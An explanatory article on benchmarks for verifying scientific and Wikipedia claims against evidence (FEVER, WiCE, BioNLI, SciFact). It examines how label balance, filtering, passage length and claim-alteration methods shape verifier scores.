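# Benchmarks for checking scientific claims against evidence: how label balance and evidence length shape verifier accuracy

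## What a claim-verification benchmark measures

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text (the evidence passage) supports a statement (the claim). A verifier is any model that reads the two and returns a verdict. A claim-verification benchmark is a collection of such pairs, each labeled with the verdict the benchmark's makers consider correct. Researchers score a verifier by running it on every pair and counting how often its verdict matches the label. Much of the literature calls the same task natural language inference (NLI) or textual entailment, and uses "hypothesis" for the claim and "premise" for the passage.

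FEVER, WiCE and BioNLI often appear together in this field. All three fit the description above, but an item from each shows how much they differ.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) consists of short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often deliberately altered. One example the annotators were given is the claim "Schindler's List received no awards." The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence about the film, and its opening words, "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards", are enough to refute the claim.

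*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses real Wikipedia sentences as claims and the web pages they cite as passages. One claim is that Montreal's 747 shuttle bus replaced the "Aerobus", which Groupe La Québécoise had privately operated. According to the cited article, the 747 replaces La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle. That supports the claim about the replacement and, more or less, the one about the operator, but the annotators marked "privately" and "Groupe" as unsupported, so the full claim is partially supported. A verifier also has to find the relevant lines. Kamoi and colleagues report that the average passage has about 120 sentences, of which around three bear on the claim.

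In *BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022), the passage is the abstract of a biomedical paper without its conclusion, and the claim is either the real conclusion or a false one that a program produced. One example is about how uracil, a component of RNA, leaves yeast cells. The real conclusion is that the exit probably does not run on the proton gradient across the cell membrane but may use ATP, the cell's energy carrier, directly. The false conclusion is that the exit is an active process that a proton gradient and ATP both facilitate. The abstract does describe an active process, so that part is correct. To reject the rest, a reader has to connect it with the abstract's last sentence, which reports that changing the conditions that govern the proton gradient had no detectable effect on uracil transport in yeast without ATP.

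### Who uses verifiers

Fact-checkers can use a verifier to compare a public statement with a source. Wikipedia editors could run one over their citations to find sentences that the cited page does not support, which is the situation WiCE reproduces. Verifiers can also check what language models write. Kamoi and colleagues note that researchers already apply entailment models to answers to questions, summaries and dialogue.

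In that last use, the verifier is usually one part of a larger tool. VeriScore, for instance, extracts the checkable claims from a model's answer, compares each with ten web search results, and reports the share of supported claims as the answer's precision. Some developers also train language models on the verdicts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods for making models more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards a claim whenever evidence supports it, and 36% of the biographies that the trained model wrote contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. A verifier that accepts such a claim is still correct, because its verdict covers only whether the passage supports the claim.

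### Labels, and why unsupported is not refuted

FEVER has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. WiCE also has three: supported, partially supported and not supported. BioNLI has two, entailed and not entailed. Papers that follow the NLI tradition call FEVER's three labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, and *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) has a table that maps between the two sets of names. The same table maps any unrecognised output to "not enough information", so a verifier that produces gibberish can still be marked correct on items with that label. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

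The distinction between refuted and unsupported claims causes the most trouble. A passage refutes a claim if it contradicts it. A claim is unsupported if it does not fully follow from the passage, whether because the passage contradicts it, covers only part of it, or does not address it at all. Every refuted claim is therefore unsupported, but many claims are unsupported without being refuted.

Thorne and colleagues faced this problem with the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A person can hold two citizenships, so Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer does not strictly refute the claim, though many people would take it that way. Thorne and colleagues so advised their annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit, such as a sentence about Canada denying her citizenship. The uracil claim is similar. The experiment on the proton gradient used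 cells without ATP, so it arguably leaves open that the gradient and ATP work together. The false conclusion does not follow from the abstract, which is enough for BioNLI's "not entailed" label, but it is less clear whether the abstract contradicts that conclusion.

These labels describe how a claim relates to the given evidence, not whether it is true. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true but not backed by the cited page. One of their examples is the claim that the actress Irene Hervey appeared in over fifty films and numerous television series. Only the words "over fifty" lack support, and they may well be correct. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

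Published tables often blur the difference between refuted and unsupported claims. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) reduce WiCE to two labels and call the second one "Refuted", although it includes every partially supported claim. The Montreal bus claim would count as refuted under that label even though nothing in the article contradicts it, so "Unsupported" would be accurate.

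### From verdicts to scores

With two labels, every result fits into a two-by-two table. Take an imaginary benchmark of 400 items, 100 supported and 300 unsupported, and a verifier that returns these verdicts:

| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: supported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Label: unsupported | 90 | 210 | 300 |

The correct verdicts are the 90 in the top left and the 210 in the bottom right. Four scores follow.

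- Accuracy is the share of all items that the verifier gets right: (90 + 210) / 400 = 75%.
- Supported recall is the share of supported items that it gets right: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Unsupported recall is the share of unsupported items that it gets right: 210 / 300 = 70%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls: (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%.

A program that answered "unsupported" every time would also reach 75% accuracy on this benchmark, but its recalls would be 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. This is the usual argument for using balanced accuracy when the labels are uneven. Guessing between two labels also gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

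Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes more often. A verifier with 95% recall on supported claims and 65% on unsupported ones gets the same score as a verifier with those recalls reversed, but the first accepts 35% of unsupported claims, while the second rejects 35% of supported ones. Someone screening citations for errors would want the second, so the two recalls are worth checking when a paper reports them.

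### Given evidence and retrieved evidence

So far the verifier has received both the claim and the passage. Many fact-checking systems start with only the claim and have to find the evidence first, so their scores reflect both how well they search and how well they judge the claim.

FEVER began as a task of this second kind, and its first results show how much accuracy can fall when a system has to search for evidence. The baseline system of Thorne and colleagues fetched the five Wikipedia pages nearest to the claim, picked five sentences from them and passed these to a classifier. On the development set, the classifier labelled 80.8% of claims correctly when given the sentences annotators had marked as evidence. Guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. With the sentences the system had found itself, accuracy fell to 52.1%. It was 32.6% when a supported or refuted verdict counted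 only if the system had also returned the right evidence. In 58% of a sample of 961 test-set errors, the search had found no correct evidence.

The two tasks remain different, even though the models have improved enormously since 2018. The checker in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) retrieves five sentences and judges each one separately, so a claim that needs two sentences together is hard for it even before it reaches a verdict. Retrieval can also lower accuracy. In the biomedical results of *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), adding retrieved text lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 47.0% to 43.2% under a plain prompt but raised it from 42.6% to 44.0% under another.

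A single benchmark can also mix the two tasks. BioNLI comes with its passages, but the system in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) also searches the web. On a 300-item BioNLI set, its F1 (another common score) fell from 66.7% to 62.0% when its developers turned the search off. A verifier that reads only the abstract is at a disadvantage against such a system. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) give their verifier a fixed document for each claim and state that they do not offer its scores as a measure of end-to-end fact-checking. FEVER, WiCE and BioNLI scores might be comparable in this fixed-document version of the task.

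### The gap between benchmarks

Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran one verifier on all three sets. It was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, with a prompt adapted from an earlier verifier named MiniCheck. The scores are percentages:

| | FEVER | WiCE | BioNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim length (words) | 8 | 24 | 34 |
| Average passage length (words) | 305 | 1,316 | 187 |
| Supported recall | 94.2 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
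| Unsupported recall | 96.6 | 78.8 | 70.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.4 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

The verifier's scores on FEVER and BioNLI are almost 18 points apart, even though every column uses the same model and prompt. This may be partly because the verifier is better at Wikipedia than at biomedicine, but several other things also change between the columns.

The meaning of "unsupported" varies between benchmarks. The FEVER set here has 6,605 claims, about half supported and half refuted, so it apparently leaves out claims with not enough information, and every unsupported claim is apparently an outright contradiction. In WiCE, most unsupported claims are partly right. In BioNLI, they are conclusions that a program has altered, sometimes by a single word. Passage length also varies, but BioNLI has the lowest score despite having the shortest passages.

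A verifier's accuracy can also depend on its prompt. The MiniCheck prompt defines a claim as supported only if the document backs every piece of information in it. Another of Roy Dipta and Ferraro's prompts omits this definition and allows the model to use "previous knowledge". With that prompt, QwQ-32B accepted far more claims on BioNLI. Its recall rose to 93.9% on supported claims but fell to 50.8% on unsupported ones, and its balanced accuracy dropped to 72.3%. Its balanced accuracy on FEVER barely changed (95.6%), so the gap between the two benchmarks grew from 18 points to 23 with the same model and data.

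Even the order of the benchmarks by difficulty differs between papers. In the table above, QwQ-32B scores almost 15 points higher on FEVER than on WiCE. In the 2026 results of Roy Dipta and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, every verifier does better on WiCE than on FEVER. Their own 7-billion-parameter model has a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on WiCE and 74.1% on FEVER, and a 32-billion-parameter baseline has 91.3% and 68.6%. These are different verifiers from QwQ-32B, but it is unlikely that all of them are weak on short claims about films and singers. More likely, the FEVER items in the two papers differ in their labels, their passages or how the researchers selected them.

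When a verifier scores 95 on one set and 77 on another, part of the gap may come from the verifier and part from the labels, the passages, and the way people or programs made the items.

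## Where the claims and evidence passages come from

Benchmark makers can write claims themselves, as Thorne and colleagues did for FEVER, or collect sentences that others wrote for another purpose, as Kamoi and colleagues did for WiCE. SciFact, a benchmark of biomedical claims, combines the two methods. In each case, a few steps in building the benchmark largely determined the share of supported claims and the length of the passages, though the makers often took those steps for other reasons.

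### Writing claims from Wikipedia

Thorne and colleagues started from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages. Annotators saw one sentence at a time and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. They also received the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to, because the source sentence alone would mostly have led to paraphrases. For example, an annotator could combine a sentence listing the countries that border India with the linked page on China to write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

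The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. Their guidelines had these examples, all based on the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Change | Altered claim | If the original is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Also true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Could be either |
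| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Could be either |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Could be either |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Also true |

Only the negation is certain to be false, so the type of change does not determine the label. Annotators assigned labels in a second stage. They knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, and looked for evidence to label it as supported, refuted or not enough information. They also threw out claims that were too vague to judge, about 6.6% of the total.

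Annotators saw the opening section of the Wikipedia page on a claim's subject and of the pages it linked to. They could add any other Wikipedia page, but only its opening section. If they found enough evidence to support or refute the claim, they marked the sentences they relied on. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence.

This limits how long a FEVER passage can be, but the actual length depends on how later users use the material. The marked sentences alone make a very short passage, but the FEVER passages that Roy Dipta and Ferraro used average 305 words, so they must contain a lot of surrounding text.

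Claims labelled as not having enough information have no marked evidence sentences, so a benchmark's builders have to choose passages for them. Thorne and colleagues tried using a sentence from the page their search ranked closest to the claim, and using a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. Their best classifier got 80.8% of claims right with sentences from the closest page and 88.0% with random sentences, presumably because an unrelated sentence is easy to recognise. Using random text for these claims can therefore raise verifiers' scores even when the claims stay the same.

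The label counts below are for the splits that FEVER's public competition used, as listed by Zhou, Han and colleagues (2019), in *GEAR*:

| Split | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |
| Test | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

Thorne and colleagues list development and test splits, each half this size, plus a reserved set with 6,666 claims per label. Both versions total 185,445 claims. The organisers apparently merged the two smaller splits into one development set and used the reserved claims as the test set.

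The writing and labelling produced 185,445 claims, of which 50% are supported, 23% refuted and 26% labelled not enough information. Supported claims are unsurprisingly the largest group, since every unaltered claim came from a Wikipedia sentence and two of the six changes keep a claim true. Thorne and colleagues then balanced the development and test splits by drawing the same number of claims for each label, which left the training split slightly more uneven than the whole, at 55% supported.

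A program that always answered "supported" would thus be right 55% of the time on the training split and 33% of the time on the test split. Developers who train on FEVER have to correct for this. In *BEVERS*, DeHaven and Scott (2023) repeated examples with the rarer labels when training the sentence selector, and gave those labels extra weight when training the part that returns the verdict.

### Taking claims as they stand

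WiCE's claims are sentences that Wikipedia editors wrote and gave a source. Kamoi and colleagues took them from the data behind SIDE, a system for finding better citations introduced in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022). SIDE covers only citations of web pages, so WiCE excludes sentences that rest on books or journal articles.

Kamoi and colleagues fetched the cited pages again from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept the whole text, including stray lines such as "Click for more". As a result, the average passage has about 120 sentences of 14 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or around 1,700 tokens in total. Some passages combine two cited pages. Kamoi and colleagues dropped sentences with three or more citations, which kept the passages from growing longer.

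The development set began with 4,545 claims, of which 739 (16.3%) remained after filtering. Most of the removals had technical causes. Pages were missing from Wikipedia or Common Crawl, citations appeared in the middle of sentences, or the software failed to extract an article's text. Removing these claims and applying the limit on citations left 1,661. Two further filters, based on the claims' content, reduced the set to 739.

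Both filters used subclaims. Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, split every claim into separate facts after seeing six worked examples. One sentence describes where a man named Howard lives and adds that he shares his home with his wife, who is a doctor, and their dog. The model produced four subclaims:

- Howard lives in Camden, London.
- Cerys, his wife, is a doctor.
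- The couple have a dog named Archie.
- Archie is a Jack Russell Terrier.

The split leaves out that Howard lives with his wife, so the whole claim could count as supported without anyone checking that part. Crowd workers found errors in 8.6% of 700 claims, and Kamoi and colleagues corrected those in the development and test sets. The finished claims have 3.0 subclaims on average.

The first filter dropped claims with only one subclaim or more than six, which removed 19.1% of the remaining development claims. Kamoi and colleagues wanted complex claims, and found that those with more than six subclaims were often lists of examples. But the number of subclaims also affects the label, because a claim is supported only if all its subclaims are. If each subclaim independently had an 80% chance of being supported, a claim with one subclaim would be supported 80% of the time, one with three 51%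 of the time, and one with six 26% of the time. Subclaims from the same sentence tend to be supported or unsupported together, so the actual decline is smaller, but dropping claims with one subclaim still removes those most likely to be supported.

The upper limit has the opposite effect, since claims with seven or more parts are the least likely to be fully supported. Kamoi and colleagues give only a combined figure for the two groups. One-part sentences are probably much more common in Wikipedia than seven-part ones, so the filter probably lowered the supported share overall, though perhaps not by much.

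The second filter, meant to remove trivially supported claims, had a larger effect. It dropped 604 of the 1,343 claims left in the development set, or 45%. Kamoi and colleagues ran RoBERTa-Large, a fairly weak verifier even then, on every subclaim and discarded a claim if the model accepted all its subclaims. The model processed the page in chunks of under 256 tokens and accepted a subclaim if it judged that any one chunk supported it.

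Nobody labelled the 604 discarded claims, so their effect on the balance can only be estimated roughly. In the finished development set, 33% of claims are supported. If that rate held for all 739 claims the filter kept, about 244 of them were supported. The share before filtering would then have been 59% if 90% of the discarded claims were supported, or 50% if 70% were. The filter would have left the balance unchanged only if the model were no better than chance at picking out supported claims. WiCE's low share of supported claims is therefore probably due in large part to the filter, and is not a reliable measure of how often Wikipedia's citations fail.

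The filter also changed which claims remain under each label. The supported claims left in WiCE are those that RoBERTa-Large wrongly rejected, at least in part, and the unsupported claims that it wrongly accepted are gone. The same model, run on WiCE with the same rule, would reject nearly every claim, so its recall would be near 0% on supported claims and near 100% on unsupported ones.

Verifiers that resemble the filter may also have this problem. T5-3B, a larger model, reached 75.1% accuracy on WiCE after training on the ANLI dataset, but only 62.8% after training on DocNLI, which was also used to train RoBERTa-Large. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that many DocNLI passages were too long for their training setup. The filter may be a second reason. Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran a much newer model, QwQ-32B, on WiCE, and its results show no sign of the problem. The model's two recalls are less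 than four points apart, so the problem probably fades as verifiers improve.

### Rewriting citations as claims

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact from sentences in scientific papers that cite another paper and report what it found. They chose papers that had been cited at least ten times and were published in well-regarded journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*, then sampled sentences that cited those papers.

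Experts and life-science students rewrote each sentence as up to three short claims. One sentence calls for more research on a signalling pathway in fat tissue and mentions, with two citations, that IL-6 signaling plays a major role in a cardiovascular disease, whose name it abbreviates. The annotator kept only the part with the citations and spelled out the abbreviation, which gave "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." The annotators did not see the cited paper's abstract, so they could not borrow its wording. FEVER's annotators worked from the same articles that later served as evidence, so Wadden and colleagues call FEVER's claims synthetic and SciFact's natural.

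This method produces hardly any refuted claims, because authors normally cite a paper for something it found. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negations of existing claims, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect. For instance, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became a claim that a high count of these unusually small red blood cells raises vulnerability to severe anemia. The expert skipped any claim that could be negated only with an obvious word such as "not".

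Annotators then compared each claim with the abstract of the cited paper, never judging claims that they had written themselves. The 1,409 claims ended up with these labels:

| Split | Supported | Refuted | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 173 | 304 |
| Development | 124 | 64 | 112 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 556 | 337 | 516 |

The number of refuted claims depends mainly on how many negations the expert wrote, and the even test split was again a choice. The 516 claims with no information are probably due in part to the use of abstracts. Wadden and colleagues used abstracts, which kept the passages short, because they are quicker to annotate than full papers and because earlier attempts with full papers had low agreement between annotators. Their annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. In many of the other cases, the finding was probably in the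 body of the paper, so with full papers a good number of these claims would probably have been labeled supported or refuted.

In its full form, SciFact also requires a system to find the right abstract among 5,183. The collection includes both the cited papers and distractors, which are papers that the citing article cites in a different paragraph. Distractors tend to cover similar subjects, which makes the search harder. They are also unlikely to contain evidence that the annotators missed, because the article's authors knew these papers and did not cite them for the claim. A large general collection would contain plenty of such evidence, and a system that found it would lose points for a correct answer.

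### What a small collection hides

Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) built *SCIFACT-OPEN* from 279 of SciFact's 300 test claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts. Annotators could not read that many for every claim, so the team used pooling, a method from research on search engines. A search system fetched 50 abstracts per claim, and four existing verifiers scored them. Annotators then read the 250 claim–abstract pairs to which each verifier gave the highest confidence scores. These sets overlapped, leaving 732 distinct pairs. Of these, 251 contained evidence, compared with 209 pairs in SciFact for the same claims.

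The next table shows results for the four verifiers and for a fifth, ARSJoint, which came out too late to be included in the pooling. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, meaning that the abstract contains evidence and the system gave it the right label. Recall is the share of all known evidence that the system found and labelled correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The second figure in each cell is for the larger collection.

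| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 | 68.2 → 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 75.8 → 54.7 | 63.5 → 46.5 | 69.1 → 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 | 72.5 → 52.4 |
| MultiVerS10 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 73.0 → 53.0 | 67.6 → 51.3 |
| ARSJoint | 72.2 → 46.1 | 70.3 → 37.6 | 71.2 → 41.4 |

Every system lost at least 16 points of F1 on the larger collection. Their scores on the small collection were within five points of each other and did not show how differently the systems behave. VerT5erini, trained without added irrelevant abstracts, still found most of the evidence, but three quarters of its answers were now wrong. MultiVerS, trained on twenty irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, stayed as precise as before but missed most of the evidence.

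Part of ARSJoint's 30-point loss comes from the scoring method, which counts any pair the annotators did not read as containing no evidence. They read none of the pairs that only ARSJoint had found. When Wadden and colleagues rescored each of the other four systems without the evidence that only that system had contributed, three of them lost about 15% of their F1. ParagraphJoint, for example, fell from 50.3 to 42.3, close to ARSJoint's 41.4.

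These scores depend heavily on search, and the loss looks much smaller when only the final verdict is scored. In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) gave a verifier SciFact's supported and refuted claims with ten sentences retrieved from 20.6 million biomedical abstracts. Its F1 was 76 to 77, depending on the search method, against 82.8 with the gold evidence. However, 456 of the 693 claims were supported, so labeling every claim as supported would give an F1 of 79.4, higher than the verifier's score with retrieved evidence. The small loss is therefore little indication of how well the verifier copes with a large collection.

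The larger collection also cast doubt on some of the labels. Vladika and Matthes point out that "no information" in SciFact means only that its own collection has no evidence, and they left those claims out. No claim in SciFact is both supported and refuted. In SciFact-Open, 81 claims have evidence from at least two abstracts, and 16 of those have both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggests a lower risk of thyroid cancer.

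Annotators found that the claim and the abstract were about slightly different things in 91 of the 206 pairs they checked for this. One claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reports only that women with gynecological cancer survive longer at teaching hospitals. The annotators labelled this pair as supported, although strictly the abstract doesn't support the claim because it covers only one kind of care.

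Benchmark builders who supply a passage with every claim avoid the search problem. The conflicting abstracts are still a good reason to label each pair of claim and passage rather than the claim alone.

### Natural or written claims

A dataset of natural claims starts with the label balance of its source. People usually cite pages and papers that support their claims, so citations yield many supported claims and very few refuted ones. Kamoi and colleagues used a filter to change this balance, while Wadden, Lin and colleagues used negations.

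Other sources contain more errors. *MultiVerS* (2021), the paper that presents the verifier of that name, describes the refuted claims in HealthVer, a set of COVID-19 claims, as occurring naturally in the article snippets that HealthVer's makers collected. According to *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024), HealthVer's claims are more challenging than those of other datasets. A dataset builder with a source like this doesn't need a filter or negations, but the label balance still depends on what people happened to write.

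When claims are written for a benchmark, its builders can choose how many of each kind to include, as in FEVER's test split. In BioNLI, a program alters real conclusions. Language models have made writing claims very easy. For *SciClaimHunt* (2025), the model Llama wrote negations of claims from scientific papers after seeing eight examples. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a model that generates claims from citation sentences, and a verifier trained on its output reached at least 90% of the performance of one trained on SciFact's handwritten claims. This result supports using generated claims for training, but it is weaker evidence that they make a good test, because the researchers measured both verifiers on SciFact's own claims.

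Natural claims are usually the better choice for a benchmark meant to predict how a verifier will do in practice. Imbalanced labels are fairly easy to handle afterwards, by reporting recall separately for each label or sampling equal numbers from each. But if the false claims contain mistakes that people don't make, no choice of score will fix that. Written claims make more sense when the source has almost no errors of the kind the builder wants to test, as with refuted claims in scientific citations.

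Benchmark builders who use a model to filter natural claims should also label a sample of the claims it removes. For WiCE's development set, labeling a hundred of the 604 discarded claims would have been enough to estimate the original label balance to within about ten percentage points.

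## How unsupported claims are made and what gives them away

BioNLI used nine methods to turn real conclusions into unsupported claims. Models could recognise many of these claims without the evidence. They could also do this for many claims in FEVER, where people made the changes.

### Supported claims from published abstracts

Bastan and colleagues started with open-access abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They kept those that ended with a conclusion, which they recognised by patterns such as a word beginning with "conclud". The conclusion also had to describe how one protein or chemical (the regulator) affects another (the regulated entity). Removing the conclusion from each abstract leaves a passage of 3 to 15 sentences.

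Nobody checked whether the rest of the abstract supports the conclusion. Bastan and colleagues trusted these sentences because experts had written them and other scientists had reviewed them. But a conclusion can be accurate and still go beyond the rest of its abstract. Roy Dipta and Ferraro give an example that attributes a hormonal abnormality to a genetic mutation acting in the anterior pituitary gland. Their verifier rejected it on the grounds that the abstract does not mention where the mutation acts. BioNLI counts this verdict as an error, but if the verifier read the abstract correctly, the label is wrong.

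### Seven rules for altering a conclusion

Bastan and colleagues illustrate their method with a study of abscisic acid (ABA), a plant hormone. Biologists treated barley cells with ABA, and the pH inside the cells rose from 7.11 to 7.30 within 45 minutes. The rise came before the cells expressed a gene called RAB-16, and blocking it strongly inhibited that expression. Raising the pH by other means did not trigger the gene. The biologists concluded that the pH increase is an essential part of the pathway leading to the gene's expression but is not sufficient to cause it.

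Tags in the text of each claim show which entity is the regulator and which is the regulated one. Seven of the nine alterations are simple rules:

| Alteration | What the program does | Result in the ABA conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Exchanges the two names and leaves the tags in place | pH-induced ABA increase |
| Position swap | Exchanges the two names together with their tags | pH-induced ABA increase |
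| Entity from the abstract | Replaces one entity with another of the same type from the abstract | Methylamine-induced pH increase |
| Entity from elsewhere | Replaces one entity with another of the same type that the abstract does not mention | Integrin-induced pH increase |
| Negated verb | Adds or removes a negation | The increase "is not correlated with" expression |
| Swapped number | Replaces a number with another from the abstract | A pH of 7.30 would become 7.11 |
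| Reversed direction | Replaces a word such as "increase" with its opposite | ABA-induced pH decrease |

The methylamine and number examples are hypothetical. The others come from Bastan and colleagues.

None of these rules ensures that the new sentence is false. If two proteins activate each other, swapping them leaves the claim true. The methylamine claim would be partly true, because the abstract reports that methylamine raises the pH and that such a rise does not trigger the gene. The rules can also produce claims that a reader could reject without seeing the abstract. For example, the negated ABA claim denies a correlation and then calls the increase an essential component of the pathway.

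### Claims from a language model

Bastan and colleagues expected classifiers to spot such simple edits easily, so they also had a language model write unsupported claims. They trained the model to write an abstract's conclusion from its other sentences, and collected its mistakes. To keep the model from repeating conclusions it had seen in training, they divided the abstracts into five parts, trained on four and generated sentences for the fifth, then rotated the parts. They kept a sentence if it got the relation between the two entities wrong and scored below 0.45 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

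The ninth method, constrained decoding, makes the model write a particular kind of mistake. A language model normally builds a sentence word by word, favouring the most probable continuations. Constrained decoding also keeps track of required and forbidden phrases, and favours continuations that satisfy those conditions. Bastan and colleagues used three sets of conditions:

- The sentence must contain both entities with their roles reversed.
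- The sentence must contain a different entity from the abstract in place of one of the originals. They kept the result only if it was not too similar to the real conclusion.
- The sentence should not contain the original entities in their original roles.

This gives more natural sentences than a rule does, but the label now depends on the tags being right. In the ABA conclusion they appear to be swapped, with pH tagged as the regulator and ABA as the regulated entity, even though ABA causes the pH to change. When the program prompted the model for the reverse, the model wrote that the ABA-induced increase in pH precedes the expression of RAB-16. The benchmark paper gives this sentence as an example of an unsupported claim, but the abstract supports it in almost the same words. Such errors are in the minority, since two experts judged 86% of a sample of generated sentences to be truly unsupported.

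### What the 2022 models could and could not detect

The test set has 2,000 supported claims and 7,126 unsupported ones, because the program applied every alteration that a conclusion allowed. More than half of the unsupported claims (4,000) are entity swaps, since every conclusion has two entities to swap but few contain a number. Only 123 are sentences that the language model wrote, since those had to pass the filters.

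Bastan and colleagues trained two biomedical language models, PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, on about 17,000 BioNLI claims, half of them supported. They trained each model twice, once with the abstracts and once with the claims alone. BioLinkBERT did slightly better overall, and the table gives the share of each type that it correctly labelled as unsupported:

| Alteration | Test claims | Recall with the claim alone | Recall with the abstract |
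|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 2,000 | 91% | 97% |
| Position swap | 2,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Entity from elsewhere | 1,524 | 64% | 99% |
| Negated verb | 810 | 82% | 86% |
| Reversed direction | 340 | 48% | 59% |
| Swapped number | 314 | 54% | 81% |
| Constrained decoding | 102 | 53% | 56% |
| Free generation | 21 | 33% | 57% |
| Entity from the abstract | 15 | 33% | 50% |

The abstract made little difference for the swaps and negations because the model already detected most of them without it. It helped most with entities from elsewhere, which are easy to detect with the abstract because the model only has to find a name that doesn't appear there.

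Claims that reverse the direction of a finding are the most useful test here. To catch one, a model has to compare the claim's direction with the results in the abstract, and BioLinkBERT caught only 59% of them. The other three difficult types have too few claims to draw much of a conclusion. With 15 claims, one verdict changes recall by almost seven percentage points.

The overall scores were 0.76 and 0.77 with the abstract, and 0.64 and 0.65 without it. Bastan and colleagues call this score macro F1, which normally means calculating F1 for each label and averaging the two, but their published figures fit a different calculation. BioLinkBERT's 0.76 for all unsupported claims is the plain average of the nine recalls in the last column. The same average matches the published figure, to within rounding, for both models and every training setup. The 15 claims with an entity from the abstract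 therefore count as much as the 2,000 name swaps.

When each type is weighted by its number of claims, BioLinkBERT caught about 93% of the unsupported claims with the abstract and 80% without it. The score of 0.77 therefore makes BioNLI's unsupported claims look much harder for a trained model than they were, and most of the model's success did not depend on the evidence.

Changing the training data had mixed effects. Bastan and colleagues also trained on a set of 5,544 claims in which no rule accounted for more than 500. BioLinkBERT's recall rose from 56% to 68% on constrained decoding but fell from 59% to 49% on reversed directions. Its F1 on supported claims fell from 0.77 to 0.69. This set has only a third as many claims as the original, so its size may have contributed to these changes along with the new mix of rules.

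Bastan and colleagues also grouped each conclusion in the development set with all its altered versions, and report that the models never got a whole group right. This is hard to reconcile with the table. At the recalls shown there, BioLinkBERT would get about 810 altered claims in the development set wrong, so at least 2,190 of the 3,000 conclusions would have no mistakes among their altered versions. For no group to be fully correct, the model would have to reject the real conclusion in each of those groups, or nearly three quarters of all real conclusions. But an F1 of 0.77 on supported claims is possible only if it rejects at most 37%. Unless the models did far worse on the development set than on the test set, one of the two results is wrong.

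Scoring whole groups is still a good idea, because a verifier that accepts both a conclusion and its opposite gets half of that pair right without telling them apart.

### The entity tags

Bastan and colleagues attribute the high recall on swaps to the tags. A model can learn that the regulator usually comes first, as the subject of the sentence, and that the regulated entity follows. A position swap moves the tags along with the names, so the model can detect the swapped claim from the order of the tags.

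That explanation does not work for name swaps, at least judging by the ABA example, because the tags stay in place. BioLinkBERT still caught 91% of these swaps without the abstract, so there must be other clues. A model could learn from thousands of training examples which substances usually act as regulators. Some swaps also leave nonsensical phrases. The abstract writes the pH inside the cell as "pH(i)", so swapping the names produces "ABA(i) increase".

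A benchmark user can remove the tags, but this can create duplicate claims. Without tags, the name swap and the position swap of the ABA conclusion are the same sentence. This should happen whenever the program exchanges only the tagged names, because the two methods differ only in where the tags end up. Every conclusion in the development and test sets has both swaps, so removing the tags could leave up to 3,000 duplicates in the development set and 2,000 in the test set. The training set should not have these duplicates, since the program altered each conclusion there only once. Comparing the claims as plain text would give the exact number. Stony Brook NLP's *What is BioNLI?* offers the training and development sets for download, and the test set on request.

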